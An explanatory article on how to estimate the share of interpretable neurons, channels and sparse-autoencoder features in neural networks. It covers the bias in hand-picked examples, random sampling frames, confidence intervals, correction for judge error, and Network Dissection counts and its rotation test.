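# Base rates of interpretable neurons and features in random samples

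## Units, features and the question of how many are interpretable

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and the next layer computes its own list from that one. Training sets the weights in these computations, and nobody decides in advance what any one number should stand for. Interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what the numbers represent. They often start by taking one number, finding the inputs that make it large, and checking whether those inputs have anything in common.

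Papers in the field show components that clearly respond to curved edges, to dog heads, or to text in base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). A reader who sees only those figures can't tell whether such components make up most of the network or a small part of it. Finding out takes random samples or complete counts, and some care about what one is counting.

### Neurons, channels and features

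A unit is any single component whose activity someone inspects. In practice that means a neuron, a convolutional channel or a sparse-autoencoder feature.

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activations, so a layer that produces 512 numbers has 512 neurons, one for each number. It makes sense to study these coordinates rather than arbitrary mixtures of them because many layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates in layers of this sort. Other parts of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, have only linear operations on either side. There, one could rotate the coordinates, compensate in the neighbouring weights, and get exactly the same outputs,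 so there is no special reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

In image networks, a convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image, so one filter produces a whole map of numbers. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an essay on picturing what image networks respond to, distinguishes the neuron at one position from the channel, which is the entire map. Since all positions share the same weights, it is natural to ask what the whole channel responds to, and vision papers often write "neuron" or "unit" when they mean a channel. Under this usage, a layer with 256 channels has 256 units, however many positions each map has.

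A sparse-autoencoder feature is not part of the original network at all. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller model that researchers train to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the idea as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

where x is the layer's list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction (a particular mixture of neurons), and each f is a number that gives how strongly that direction is present on this input. The autoencoder computes every f with a weighted sum of the activations followed by a ReLU. Training penalises two things, the squared error of the reconstruction and the total size of the f values, and the second penalty pushes most of them to zero on any given input. One learned direction, with its activation f, is one feature.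 Some researchers call it a latent.

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, which matters when counting the interpretable ones. For a layer with 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features and concentrated on one with 4,096. Some features stop activating during training, which also matters for counting. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these features to make them useful, but a finished dictionary can still contain dead features, which never or almost never activate.

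In the narrow sense, a "feature" is one learned direction in an SAE's dictionary, which may or may not be interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses the word more broadly, for any representation in the model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. By that definition, 100% of features are interpretable, so there is nothing to measure.

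### Top activating examples

The standard evidence about a unit is its top activating examples, the inputs on which it responds most strongly. To find them, a researcher runs a large collection of images or texts through the network, records the unit's activation on each, and sorts the inputs by activation. For text, Elhage and colleagues typically used 20 snippets of a few paragraphs each, with tokens (words or pieces of words) shaded red according to how strongly the neuron fired on them. If nearly all the red falls on phrases about music, the obvious guess is that the neuron responds to music.

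An interpretation based on a unit's top examples is only a guess, because the examples show what goes along with a high activation, which need not be what causes it. If a unit's top images all show dogs on grass, you can't tell from the pictures alone whether it responds to the dog or the grass. For this reason, *Feature Visualization* also recommends starting from random noise and adjusting the image step by step until the unit responds strongly, so that whatever appears in the picture is there because it raised the activation. This technique can also mislead. In a single optimised image, one channel in the essay seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. More varied optimised images suggested that it detected fur texture instead, and the dataset examples broadly supported this; one of them showed a spoon with much the same colour and texture as dog fur.

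Top examples also show only a unit's strongest activations. A neuron might fire strongly on music and weakly on a dozen other things. In a caveat added after publication, Elhage and colleagues wrote that this problem had made them more pessimistic about their measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one clear meaning at high activation would usually have one clear meaning across its whole range. They had also pointed out that evaluators mostly did not see examples of the suspected pattern on which the neuron did not fire. A neuron that fires on only some kinds of music would therefore look the same to them as one that fires on all music.

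Much stronger evidence is possible, but it takes more time to gather. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, gives seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. One argument uses dataset examples. For others, the researchers drew synthetic curves at many angles, rotated real images to see one neuron stop responding as the next took over, read the detection algorithm from the weights, and set the weights by hand to build a working copy. This is a lot of work for a handful of units, so studies of hundreds of units mostly rely on something closer to a quick look at the examples that activate each unit most strongly.

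### Polysemantic units and superposition

The inputs that activate a unit most strongly often have no single theme. *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In* both discuss the same unit of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and *Zoom In* adds that it also responds to cat legs. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Units that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic.

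Whether the things a unit responds to are unrelated is a human judgement. Elhage and colleagues concede that they can't entirely rule out some deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, though they think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped separate things together. A unit that responds to varied inputs isn't necessarily polysemantic. Olah and colleagues describe a unit that responds to dog heads facing either left or right, and they count it as detecting one thing, a dog's head in any pose.

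The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. Roughly, a layer represents more properties of the input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, which is spread over many neurons and overlaps slightly with the others. An n-dimensional space has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but it can have vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap does little harm as long as the properties rarely occur together.

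*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with a small example. A single number h stores two properties, each either present (1) or absent (0), as the first minus the second. If h is 1, the first property is present; if h is −1, the second is; if h is 0, neither is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and h is again 0. If each property independently appears on one input in a hundred, this happens on one input in ten thousand. One number can therefore store both properties with few errors, but it then responds to two unrelated things.

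*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls superposition a widely accepted explanation of polysemanticity, but it isn't proven, and other mechanisms can also make neurons polysemantic. Shi and colleagues note that two properties can lie along orthogonal directions that are at 45 degrees to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both properties, even though the layer has plenty of room to represent them separately. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron that must help predict the next token in four distinct situations. Firing in two of the four gives a lower training loss than firing in one, so training favours a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each mechanism contributes in a real trained model.

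Why a neuron responds to several unrelated properties hardly matters for a count of interpretable neurons, but the superposition hypothesis does affect what to expect. Elhage and colleagues argue that, if it is right, especially important properties might have their own neurons while most have to share, and no choice of coordinates would make the whole layer interpretable. This is why researchers train dictionaries with more entries than the layer has neurons. It also means that the share of neurons that are interpretable can't be substituted for the share of SAE features that are, or vice versa.

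### "Interpretable" is a verdict

Elhage and colleagues define a neuron as interpretable if its activations reliably correspond to a coherent property of the input that a person can put into words. They say that checking this takes too long, so they tested something less ambitious, whether a neuron suggests a plausible interpretation after a small amount of human attention. One of the paper's authors spent one to two minutes on each neuron's top snippets and marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

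Every published share depends on a rule like this, called its criterion, which needs a judge, some evidence and a pass mark. Changing any of these can change the share even if the network stays the same. A stricter judge passes fewer units, and the same judge might pass fewer after seeing weak activations as well as strong ones. The judge can also be a program. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) uses one that passes a unit when the image regions where it fires overlap enough with a concept that people have labelled. In other studies, a language model writes a description of the unit, and the pass mark is an explanation score, which measures how well the description predicts the unit's activations.

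As Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, a quick criterion makes mistakes in both directions. It passes some units on the basis of explanations that closer study would refute, and fails others because nobody thought of a simple description in time. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of neurons that turned out to detect fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other, which helps find the edge of an object against a blurred background. A judge with a two-minute limit could easily have failed all of them. Some units may also track something coherent that people have no word for. Barez and colleagues allow for such concepts, so a fail doesn't show that a unit plays no meaningful role in the network.

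Passing an interpretability test shows only that a unit's activity correlates with something a person can name. To test whether later layers use the unit for that purpose, researchers have to intervene by changing its activation and observing the effect on the output.

The base rate is the share of units in a stated population that meet the criterion. That population might be one layer or a whole model, and researchers often drop some units before they draw a sample. The remaining units form the sampling frame, the list from which the sample is drawn. Dropping dead features, for example, can change the base rate substantially. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dictionary has 4,096 features, that 1,000 of them are dead, and that 1,500 of the live ones meet the criterion. The base rate is 48% of live features and 37% of the dictionary. Both figures are correct, so a paper that reports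 either one also needs to name the population.

### Some units, or most

A showcase example is a unit that an author picks for a figure or case study because it is clear or striking. This practice is legitimate, since a paper has to illustrate its subject and an unclear example teaches a newcomer very little. *Feature Visualization* includes a figure of random directions in a network's activations and states in the caption that they were "hand-picked for interpretability".

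The first figure of *Network Dissection* shows three units from three networks described in earlier papers. One detects table lamps in a network trained to classify places, another detects bicycle wheels in a network trained to classify objects, and the third detects people in a network trained to generate video. All three are clear, but the figure doesn't show how many other units in those networks are like them, so the lamp unit could be one of hundreds or the only one of its kind.

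The figure is enough to support the sentence it illustrates, in which Bau and colleagues write that human-interpretable concepts "sometimes emerge" in single units, because one good example shows that this happens. Such claims were worth establishing because many researchers doubted them. Elhage and colleagues describe the detailed work on curve detectors as an effort to settle that at least some neurons really are interpretable, and for that purpose seven lines of evidence on a few neurons are more useful than a brief look at a thousand. One good unit can also be useful in itself, since someone who wants to monitor a network for a particular concept needs a unit that tracks it reliably, whether or not the neighbouring units are interpretable.

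A layer's behaviour depends on all its units and on the weights that connect them to the next layer, and a weight is interpretable only if the units at both ends are. If half the units in each fully connected layer have a clear meaning, only a quarter of the connections between two adjacent layers join two clear units, and only an eighth of the paths across three layers pass through clear units alone. Polysemantic units make the remaining connections even harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues write that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that one connection amounts to 25 that nobody can consider separately.

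A claim that most units are interpretable needs different support from a claim that some are, and the same work often makes both. *Zoom In* makes a claim about most units when it says that thousands of hours of studying neurons led its authors to believe that understandable neurons (or, in some cases, other directions) are "the typical case". The essay supports this with three worked examples and the authors' experience, then warns that it may be giving an "overly rosy picture" before it turns to polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues separate the two claims more carefully. They present their case studies of individual features as what they call an existence proof, and argue in a separate part of the paper that the typical feature is interpretable.

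They also require the features together to account for a significant portion of what the layer does, as measured by the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Counting interpretable features can't establish this, because a dictionary in which every feature is interpretable could still leave out much of the layer.

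## What chosen examples and random draws each say about the share

A layer can have thousands of units, so researchers have to choose which ones to examine. How they choose determines whether readers can infer anything about the rest of the layer from the units in a figure.

### How a unit reaches a figure

One way to choose examples is to start with a concept and search for units that track it. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) tries using SAE features to adjust for a confounder, a background factor that would otherwise distort an estimate of cause and effect. The researchers chose the topic of a text as the confounder and ran 100 simulations. From a dictionary of 128 features, they inspected those that an automatic selection step had picked at least 40 times. When the topics were computers, religion and everything else, a language model's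 labels for these features included Bible references and standards for PC motherboards. This is a sensible check on the selection step, and the paper claims only "face validity" for it. But the step was meant to find features related to the topic, so the labels are very little evidence about the features it did not pick.

A search can also produce false positives by chance. If a test wrongly flags 1% of meaningless units, it will flag about 41 out of 4,096. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. The paper gives a similar demonstration using BERT, a language model, with random weights. The paper's researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and checked many directions in its activations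 for a correlation with positive or negative sentiment. Some correlations passed the usual significance threshold, although the network had learned nothing. The researchers deliberately left out the standard correction for multiple comparisons, which they expect would remove these results.

Another approach is to sort the units by a score and look at the top of the list. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scores every channel in two layers of an image network for polysemanticity and finds higher scores in the later layer. That comparison uses all the channels, but the paper describes what the layers detect by looking at the top scorers. These respond to things like fur, stripes and latticework in the earlier layer and to more complex object parts in the later one. A channel from the middle of the ranking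 might look quite different. If the score is noisy, some units will also reach the top partly by chance, and they'll tend to score lower on fresh data.

Researchers also find units by following a circuit, a group of connected units that carry out some computation. Someone who understands a curve detector can follow its largest weights into the next layer to see which units use the curves. The units they reach are all neighbours of a unit that is already clear, and they are likely to stop at the first one that nobody can make sense of. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for interpreting the internals of neural networks, warns against presenting only the circuits that were "particularly amenable to interpretation".

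The last way to find examples is to browse. Bricken and colleagues published interactive pages for the features of 90 dictionaries, where a reader can search, sort by measures such as maximum activation, or put the features in random order. They recommend the random order for an unbiased sample, but the sample stays unbiased only if the reader counts every feature they open. Someone who scrolls until they have six clear features will need to open about 60 if 10% are clear and about 600 if 1% are, and a figure showing those six could look the same in both cases. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that visual inspection can lead to cherry-picking whether or not the researcher intends it.

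### Claims that clear units exist

The two best-known papers on SAE features disclose how they chose their examples. Bricken and colleagues call the features in their case studies "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". These features respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew. Each of these categories uses a limited set of characters, so a simple program can estimate whether a string belongs to it. They give a feature for text about fantasy games as a more typical example, and such a program would be much harder to write for that category.

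Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They open with four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain sciences, and write that these are "not intended to be a representative example of all features". They use the four only to show that interpretable features exist and, like Bricken and colleagues, leave claims about the typical feature for later.

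This defence is sound if the example is genuine, but choosing the best of several thousand candidates makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a real one. The Arabic feature is unlikely to be such a mistake. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, over 600 times the share expected if the feature ignored script. Chance is very unlikely to produce a ratio that high, even in 4,096 attempts. Bricken and colleagues also found a closely matching feature (correlation 0.91) in a second model trained from a different random start, and switching off the original feature made the first model worse at predicting Arabic text.

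The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a more complicated case because it isn't obvious exactly what it represents. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical blog post, argues that the name fits only the strongest activations, which it estimates are under 10% of the total from a rough reading of a graph. Anthropic's own automatic ratings class the median text that activates the feature as irrelevant to the bridge. One commenter replied that counting every activation equally is misleading because strong activations have more effect on the model's output. Both points seem right. Templeton and colleagues have good evidence that the feature means the bridge when it is strongly active, and they also report that weaker activations include similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments. Someone using the feature to detect only texts that mention the bridge would have to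 set a high threshold and accept some misses.

Leavitt and Morcos argue instead that showing a type of neuron exists proves little. If researchers predict that a network contains neurons selective for some property and then find a few, they still don't know how many they would have found by chance, or whether the network needs them. In 2017, researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in a network that had learned to predict text, but Leavitt and Morcos cite a later study in which removing it had minimal effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. They would prefer predictions that can fail in more ways, for instance that removing neurons selective for curves will hurt accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. Bricken and colleagues come closer to this by switching off individual features and measuring the effect, but their results cover only the features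 they tested.

A list of chosen examples is also poor evidence that a feature is missing from a dictionary. In the same blog post, the author took 22 safety-related features that Templeton and colleagues had listed from their smallest dictionary and looked for counterparts among those listed from their largest, which has 32 times as many features. The author counted only seven and concluded that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features. A commenter objected that the published lists weren't exhaustive and was 80% confident that a proper search of the larger dictionary would find at least some of the missing features. In another comment, someone asked how Anthropic had found the listed features, since they didn't look like the result of random checking. Without knowing that, a reader can't tell whether the other 15 are missing from the dictionary or only from the list.

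### Six clear units

Suppose researchers search a layer of 4,096 units and publish six clear examples. The share of clear units in the layer is then at least about 0.15%, but it could be anything up to 100%. No statistical technique can narrow this range, because a thorough search will almost certainly produce six good examples whether the layer contains 40 clear units or 4,000.

Now suppose that the authors drew six units at random and all six were clear. If the true share is p, the probability of this result is p × p × p × p × p × p, or p⁶. With a share of 50%, it would happen only once in 64 attempts. To find the share at which it would happen one time in 20, set p⁶ = 0.05, which gives

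p = 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.61.

If six units are drawn at random from a layer and all six are clear, we can say with 95% confidence that more than about 61% of the layer is clear, because any smaller share would produce six out of six less than 5% of the time. A figure showing six units found by searching could contain the same six, but it would establish only that the layer has at least six clear units. Even 100 clear units found this way would raise the guaranteed minimum to only 2.4% of the layer.

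Estimating the share of interpretable units requires knowing how many units the authors examined and how they chose them, which the pictures can't show. If the six pictured units were the only clear ones in a random sample of 60, the best estimate of the share would be 10%.

Hand-picked units may not be much clearer than the rest. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a channel and then chose which of two new images activated it strongly. Some trials used random channels. Others used channels that *Feature Visualization* had singled out as interpretable, plus the researchers' own picks for two layers where that paper had none. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference wasn't significant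 (p = 0.59 with photographs as references and p = 0.18 with synthetic images).

This is some evidence against a very large gap, but ten participants are too few to be conclusive. The task was also easy. It used the images with the most extreme activations, and participants who had photographs as references were right 92% of the time overall, which left little room for higher accuracy on the hand-picked channels.

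### Published criticism of chosen examples

*Toward Transparent AI* calls cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". The survey accepts that a successful example can illustrate a method or provide a specific insight, but objects to judging the method by its best cases. This leads people to overestimate what the method can do, and the survey cites a dozen works in which methods performed well on only a fraction of examples. Cherry-picking also misdirects research. If some computations are naturally easier for people to understand, methods that explain only those will produce the best figures and attract the most effort, even if they are useless for the rest of the network.

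The survey recommends testing methods on neurons and tasks that researchers have sampled "randomly or adversarially", and saying explicitly when a method works only in limited cases. An adversarial sample consists of cases that someone chose because they were likely to defeat the method, so it's useful for finding out how badly the method can fail. Like a showcase, it can't provide a base rate, because the cases weren't drawn at random.

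Leavitt and Morcos argue that a striking image gives readers a strong feeling of understanding, whether or not it is accurate, and encourages them to assume that the image represents the neuron, that the neuron handles a distinct part of the task, and that the neuron represents the network. They advise showing where an example falls in the distribution of the measured quantity. For example, a caption could give a channel's rank on the paper's score, such as 12th of 512. This would take almost no effort and would make many showcase figures much more informative.

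*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the problem as one of statistical inference. According to the paper, researchers should report uncertainty, test their findings against alternatives such as a randomised network, and state the scope of each claim. If they considered only a few candidate explanations, they should tell readers, who should treat that restriction as an assumption. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. This exemption can reasonably cover most showcases, but not once researchers use them to describe the typical unit.

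### Drawing units at random

A random draw starts with a sampling frame, the set of features to draw from. Bricken and colleagues started with a dictionary of 4,096 features and removed 168 dead ones and 292 "ultralow density" ones, which fire on fewer than one in a million examples. This left 3,636, or 89%. Templeton and colleagues report that about 2% of features were dead in their dictionary of one million, 35% in the one of four million, and 65% in the one of 34 million. Dead features have no activating examples to interpret, so at most 35% of the largest dictionary could pass a test based on such examples, however clear its live features are.

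The share of features counted as "dead" also depends on how much text is checked. Templeton and colleagues checked 10 million tokens, while Bricken and colleagues checked 100 million examples. A feature that fires at random on one token in 50 million has about an 82% chance of never firing in 10 million tokens, but about a 14% chance in 100 million. The choice of text can have a similar effect. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automatic scoring, notes that its choice of corpus determined which features it could score, and calls this a small selection bias.

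A uniform draw gives every unit the same chance of selection. In convolutional networks, later layers typically have more units, so they would dominate such a sample. To avoid this, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, repeating this to get 84 units for each network. They left out the very first convolutional layers, whose filters people can inspect directly.

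Drawing a layer at random and then a channel within it is a good way to cover a network's layers evenly, but it doesn't estimate the share of all channels that are interpretable. If a network has one layer of 64 channels, of which 80% are interpretable, and another of 1,024 channels, of which 40% are, drawing layers first gives an expected share of 60%, while drawing uniformly from all channels gives 42%. Reporting the results for each layer lets readers calculate both figures, by weighting the layers equally or by size.

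The program in *Network Dissection* can check every unit in a layer, so its result has no sampling error for that layer, although it can still be wrong about individual units. A person spending two minutes per unit would need about 137 hours to check a layer of 4,096 units, but only two hours to check a sample of 60. The precision of a sample depends mostly on how many units it contains, not on the size of the layer. Sixty units from a layer of 512 give an interval only about 6% narrower than 60 from a layer of a million.

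The judge shouldn't know which group a unit comes from. When Bricken and colleagues compared features with neurons, one of them did the scoring, so they hid from him which were which. Blinding makes the comparison fairer, provided that the judge can't guess the group from the examples. It does much less to make the absolute share accurate, because a generous judge can pass too many units in both groups.

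### Sampling error and judges' errors

Suppose that a judge passes 21 of 60 randomly drawn neurons, which is 35%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true share. With an observed share p, a sample of n units and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 21 of 60, the Wilson interval is centred on 35.9% and runs from about 24% to 48%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives much the same answer here but is unreliable for small samples with extreme results. If six out of six units pass, it gives an interval of 100% to 100%, whereas Wilson's gives 61% to 100%.

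An interval of 24% to 48% is wide enough to affect comparisons between layers or models. If the judge passes 21 of 60 neurons in one layer and 30 of 60 in another, the gap is 15 percentage points, but two layers with the same true share would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. To estimate a share near 35% to within five points, the judge would need about 350 units, which would take nearly 12 hours at two minutes each.

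The Wilson interval covers only the luck of the draw and takes every verdict as correct. Judges make two kinds of mistake, and two numbers describe how often. Sensitivity is the proportion of truly interpretable units that the judge passes, and specificity is the proportion of the others that the judge fails. If the true share is s, the judge passes s × sensitivity units correctly and (1 − s) × (1 − specificity) by mistake. Adding these gives the observed share, and solving for s gives

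s = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a generous judge passes 90% of the interpretable units and wrongly passes 20% of the others, an observed share of 35% corresponds to a true share of (0.35 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.70, or about 21%. If a stricter judge passes only 60% of the interpretable units and 5% of the others, the same observed share corresponds to a true share of about 55%. These error rates are invented, but they could be realistic for someone who spends two minutes on each unit.

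The correction also widens the interval. For the generous judge, 24% to 48% becomes 6% to 39%, even if the error rates are known exactly. In practice, someone would have to estimate those rates by examining a random subset of both passes and fails much more thoroughly, which adds uncertainty. Estimating them also requires a more reliable standard than the quick judgement, and people may disagree about what that standard is because interpretability is so loosely defined.

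### Counting features or counting firings

A uniform draw is as likely to pick a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens as one that fires once in 1,000. Besides their lists of features, Bricken and colleagues offer a view of 25 texts that shows every feature active on each token. Anyone who picks from a view like this will tend to pick features that fire often.

The difference can be large. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features. Of these, 8,000 fire at a rate of 0.00001 per token, and 80% of them are interpretable. The other 2,000 fire at a rate of 0.001 per token, and 40% of them are interpretable. In total, 6,400 + 800 = 7,200 features are interpretable, so the expected share in a uniform random sample is 72%.

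Drawing by firing means multiplying each group's size by its firing rate. An average token activates 8,000 × 0.00001 = 0.08 rare features and 2,000 × 0.001 = 2 common ones, for a total of 2.08. The interpretable ones contribute 0.064 + 0.8 = 0.864, so the share is 0.864 / 2.08, or about 42%. Most activations therefore come from uninterpretable features, even though most features in the dictionary are interpretable. If common features were more often interpretable than rare ones, drawing by firing would give a higher share than drawing uniformly from the dictionary.

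The share of features is more useful for learning what a dictionary contains, and the share of firings is probably more useful for explaining the model's activity on a particular text. Weighting each sampled feature by its firing rate, or by the inverse of that rate, converts one share into the other, but the result may be very imprecise. In the invented dictionary, 100 draws by firing would include only about four of the rare features, so the estimate for 80% of the dictionary would rest on those four.

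## Vision units matched automatically to labelled concepts

Network Dissection is a program that matches units to concepts people have labelled. It checks every unit in a layer, so most of the argument about its results is about its criterion for a match. In 2017, Bau and colleagues ran it on layers of several image networks, including AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152.

### How a unit gets its label

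The labels come from Broden (for "broadly and densely labelled"), a collection that the researchers assembled from five existing image datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel marked "left front cat leg" in the original dataset has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. The average number of images per concept ranges from 38 for scenes to 59,250 for colours.

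Network Dissection runs these images through the network and records a unit's activation at every position in every image. It then sets a threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed. The unit's map is much coarser than the image, so the program enlarges it by interpolation and marks every pixel above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's region. For each concept, the program then computes the intersection over union (IoU):

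IoU = (pixels in both the unit's region and the concept) / (pixels in at least one of them)

The score sums pixels across the whole dataset before dividing, and excludes images with no labels in the concept's category. It ranges from 0, when the region doesn't overlap the concept at all, to 1, when they match perfectly.

Suppose a unit's region contains 1,000 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 2,000, and the two overlap on 200. The union is 1,000 + 2,000 − 200 = 2,800 pixels, so the IoU is 200 / 2,800, or about 0.07. If no other concept scores higher, "lamp" becomes the unit's label, and the unit counts as a lamp detector because its score is above the cutoff of 0.04. Yet 80% of its region lies outside the lamp pixels, and it misses 90% of them. An overlap of 116 pixels would also have passed.

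The program also keeps only the best-matching label for each unit. Bau and colleagues show one GoogLeNet unit that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to jets and white ellipsoids. They describe these as generalisations of a concept, which seems fair for horses and dogs. But a polysemantic unit, such as one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, could also count as interpretable, with "cat" or "car" as its only label.

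### Passing units and distinct concepts

For each layer, Network Dissection gives the number of units that pass the cutoff and the number of distinct concepts those units match, which Bau and colleagues call "unique detectors". Six units that all match "tree" add six to the first count but only one to the second. The researchers mostly report unique detectors because they want to know how many different concepts a layer has separated out, but calculating a base rate requires the number of passing units.

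The laboratory where they worked has published both counts for individual layers. MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* is a results page for conv5, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, apparently after long training on photographs of places. In this layer, 39% of the units pass, but they cover only 61 distinct concepts, which is 24% of the number of units. The table below adds the same counts from the headings of nine more of the laboratory's results pages. The descriptions of training are less certain than the counts because they are inferred from the pages' addresses.

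| MIT CSAIL results page | Layer and apparent training | Units that pass | Distinct concepts ÷ units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99/256 units, 61 concepts | conv5, places, late in training | 39% | 24% |
| 102/256 units, 64 concepts | conv5, places, midway | 40% | 25% |
| 88/256 units, 29 concepts | conv5, places, early | 34% | 11% |
| 101/384 units, 38 concepts | conv3, places | 26% | 10% |
| 110/384 units, 40 concepts | conv3, places and objects | 29% | 10% |
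| 166/384 units, 20 concepts | conv4, very early | 43% | 5% |
| 60/256 units, 16 concepts | conv5, learning from movement | 23% | 6% |
| 48/256 units, 21 concepts | conv5, predicting sound | 19% | 8% |
| 37/256 units, 13 concepts | conv5, predicting the camera's motion | 14% | 5% |
| 49/384 units, 17 concepts | conv4, after a random rotation | 13% | 4% |

A layer can have a high pass rate even if many of its units detect nearly the same thing. The highest pass rate, 43%, is from a layer that had barely begun training. At least 19 of its 166 passing units are labelled "grass", and the layer matches only 20 concepts. The "grass" units may respond to little more than a green texture. In conv5, the pass rate rises only from 34% to 39% between the early and late stages, while the number of distinct concepts more than doubles.

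The number of passing units per concept in the table ranges from 1.6 to 8.3, so there is no fixed way to convert a count of concepts into a count of units. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes. The units match 93 concepts, made up of 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Each unit has only one label, so at least 93 units must pass, or 18% of the layer. The true share could be much higher, because several concepts, such as "airplane" and "head", have more than one unit. Two layers earlier, the units match 70 concepts, which gives a minimum of 14%.

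The 2020 figures aren't directly comparable with the table. The researchers had replaced Broden's human labels with the output of a segmentation model, a network that labels the pixels of an image. They also raised the share of activations counted as above the threshold from 0.5% to 1% and expanded the list to 1,825 concepts, partly by adding the top, bottom, left and right halves of objects. In the same paper, they dissected a network that generates pictures of kitchens and reported 19 objects, 41 parts, one material and six colours for one layer of 512 units. It is unclear from the wording whether these 67 are units or concepts. The pass rate is 13% if they are units and at least 13% if they are concepts.

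The ranking of networks depends on how detectors are counted. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the original study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found the largest number of unique detectors in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. When they divided this number by the number of units in the layer, VGG came first. They preferred the undivided count as a measure of the variety of concepts, but acknowledged that it might favour large networks.

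In their experiments with wider layers, increasing AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units produced many more distinct concepts, but increasing it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added no significant number. If the number of concepts stays the same while a layer grows from 768 to 2,048 units, the ratio of concepts to units falls by about 62%.

### The rotation test

With a low cutoff and a long list of concepts, almost any direction in a layer might match something. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the 256 coordinates of AlexNet's conv5. They replaced f(x), the list of activations at one position, with Qf(x), where Q is a random orthogonal matrix. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all 256 original units. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it by first applying the transpose of Q.

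Network Dissection found 80% fewer unique detectors after the rotation. If the layer began with about 60 concepts, as in the later stages of training in the table, only about 12 would remain. The count fell as the rotation increased. If interpretable directions were common throughout the space, the mixtures should have matched about as many concepts as the original units. That was a serious possibility, since an earlier study of image networks had found no difference between single units and random combinations of them.

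Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and the other on objects, and the number of concepts fell in both. When they retrained a network's upper layers on the rotated activations, its accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. A layer can therefore be about as useful for classification with far fewer units that can be labelled.

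The result is good evidence that many passing units, though not necessarily all, get their labels because of something training did to those particular coordinates. In the rotated conv4 layer in the table, 49 directions (13%) still pass, and at least 11 of them are labelled "grid". Common textures seem easy to match by accident. The 80% drop is also in the number of distinct concepts, so the number of passing units could have fallen by less.

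The program checks the whole dataset because top activating images alone can be misleading. For the concept "head", Zhou and colleagues found a random mixture of units whose top activating images looked highly consistent, although its IoU was lower than the best single unit's. Someone who looked only at those images could easily have called the mixture a head detector.

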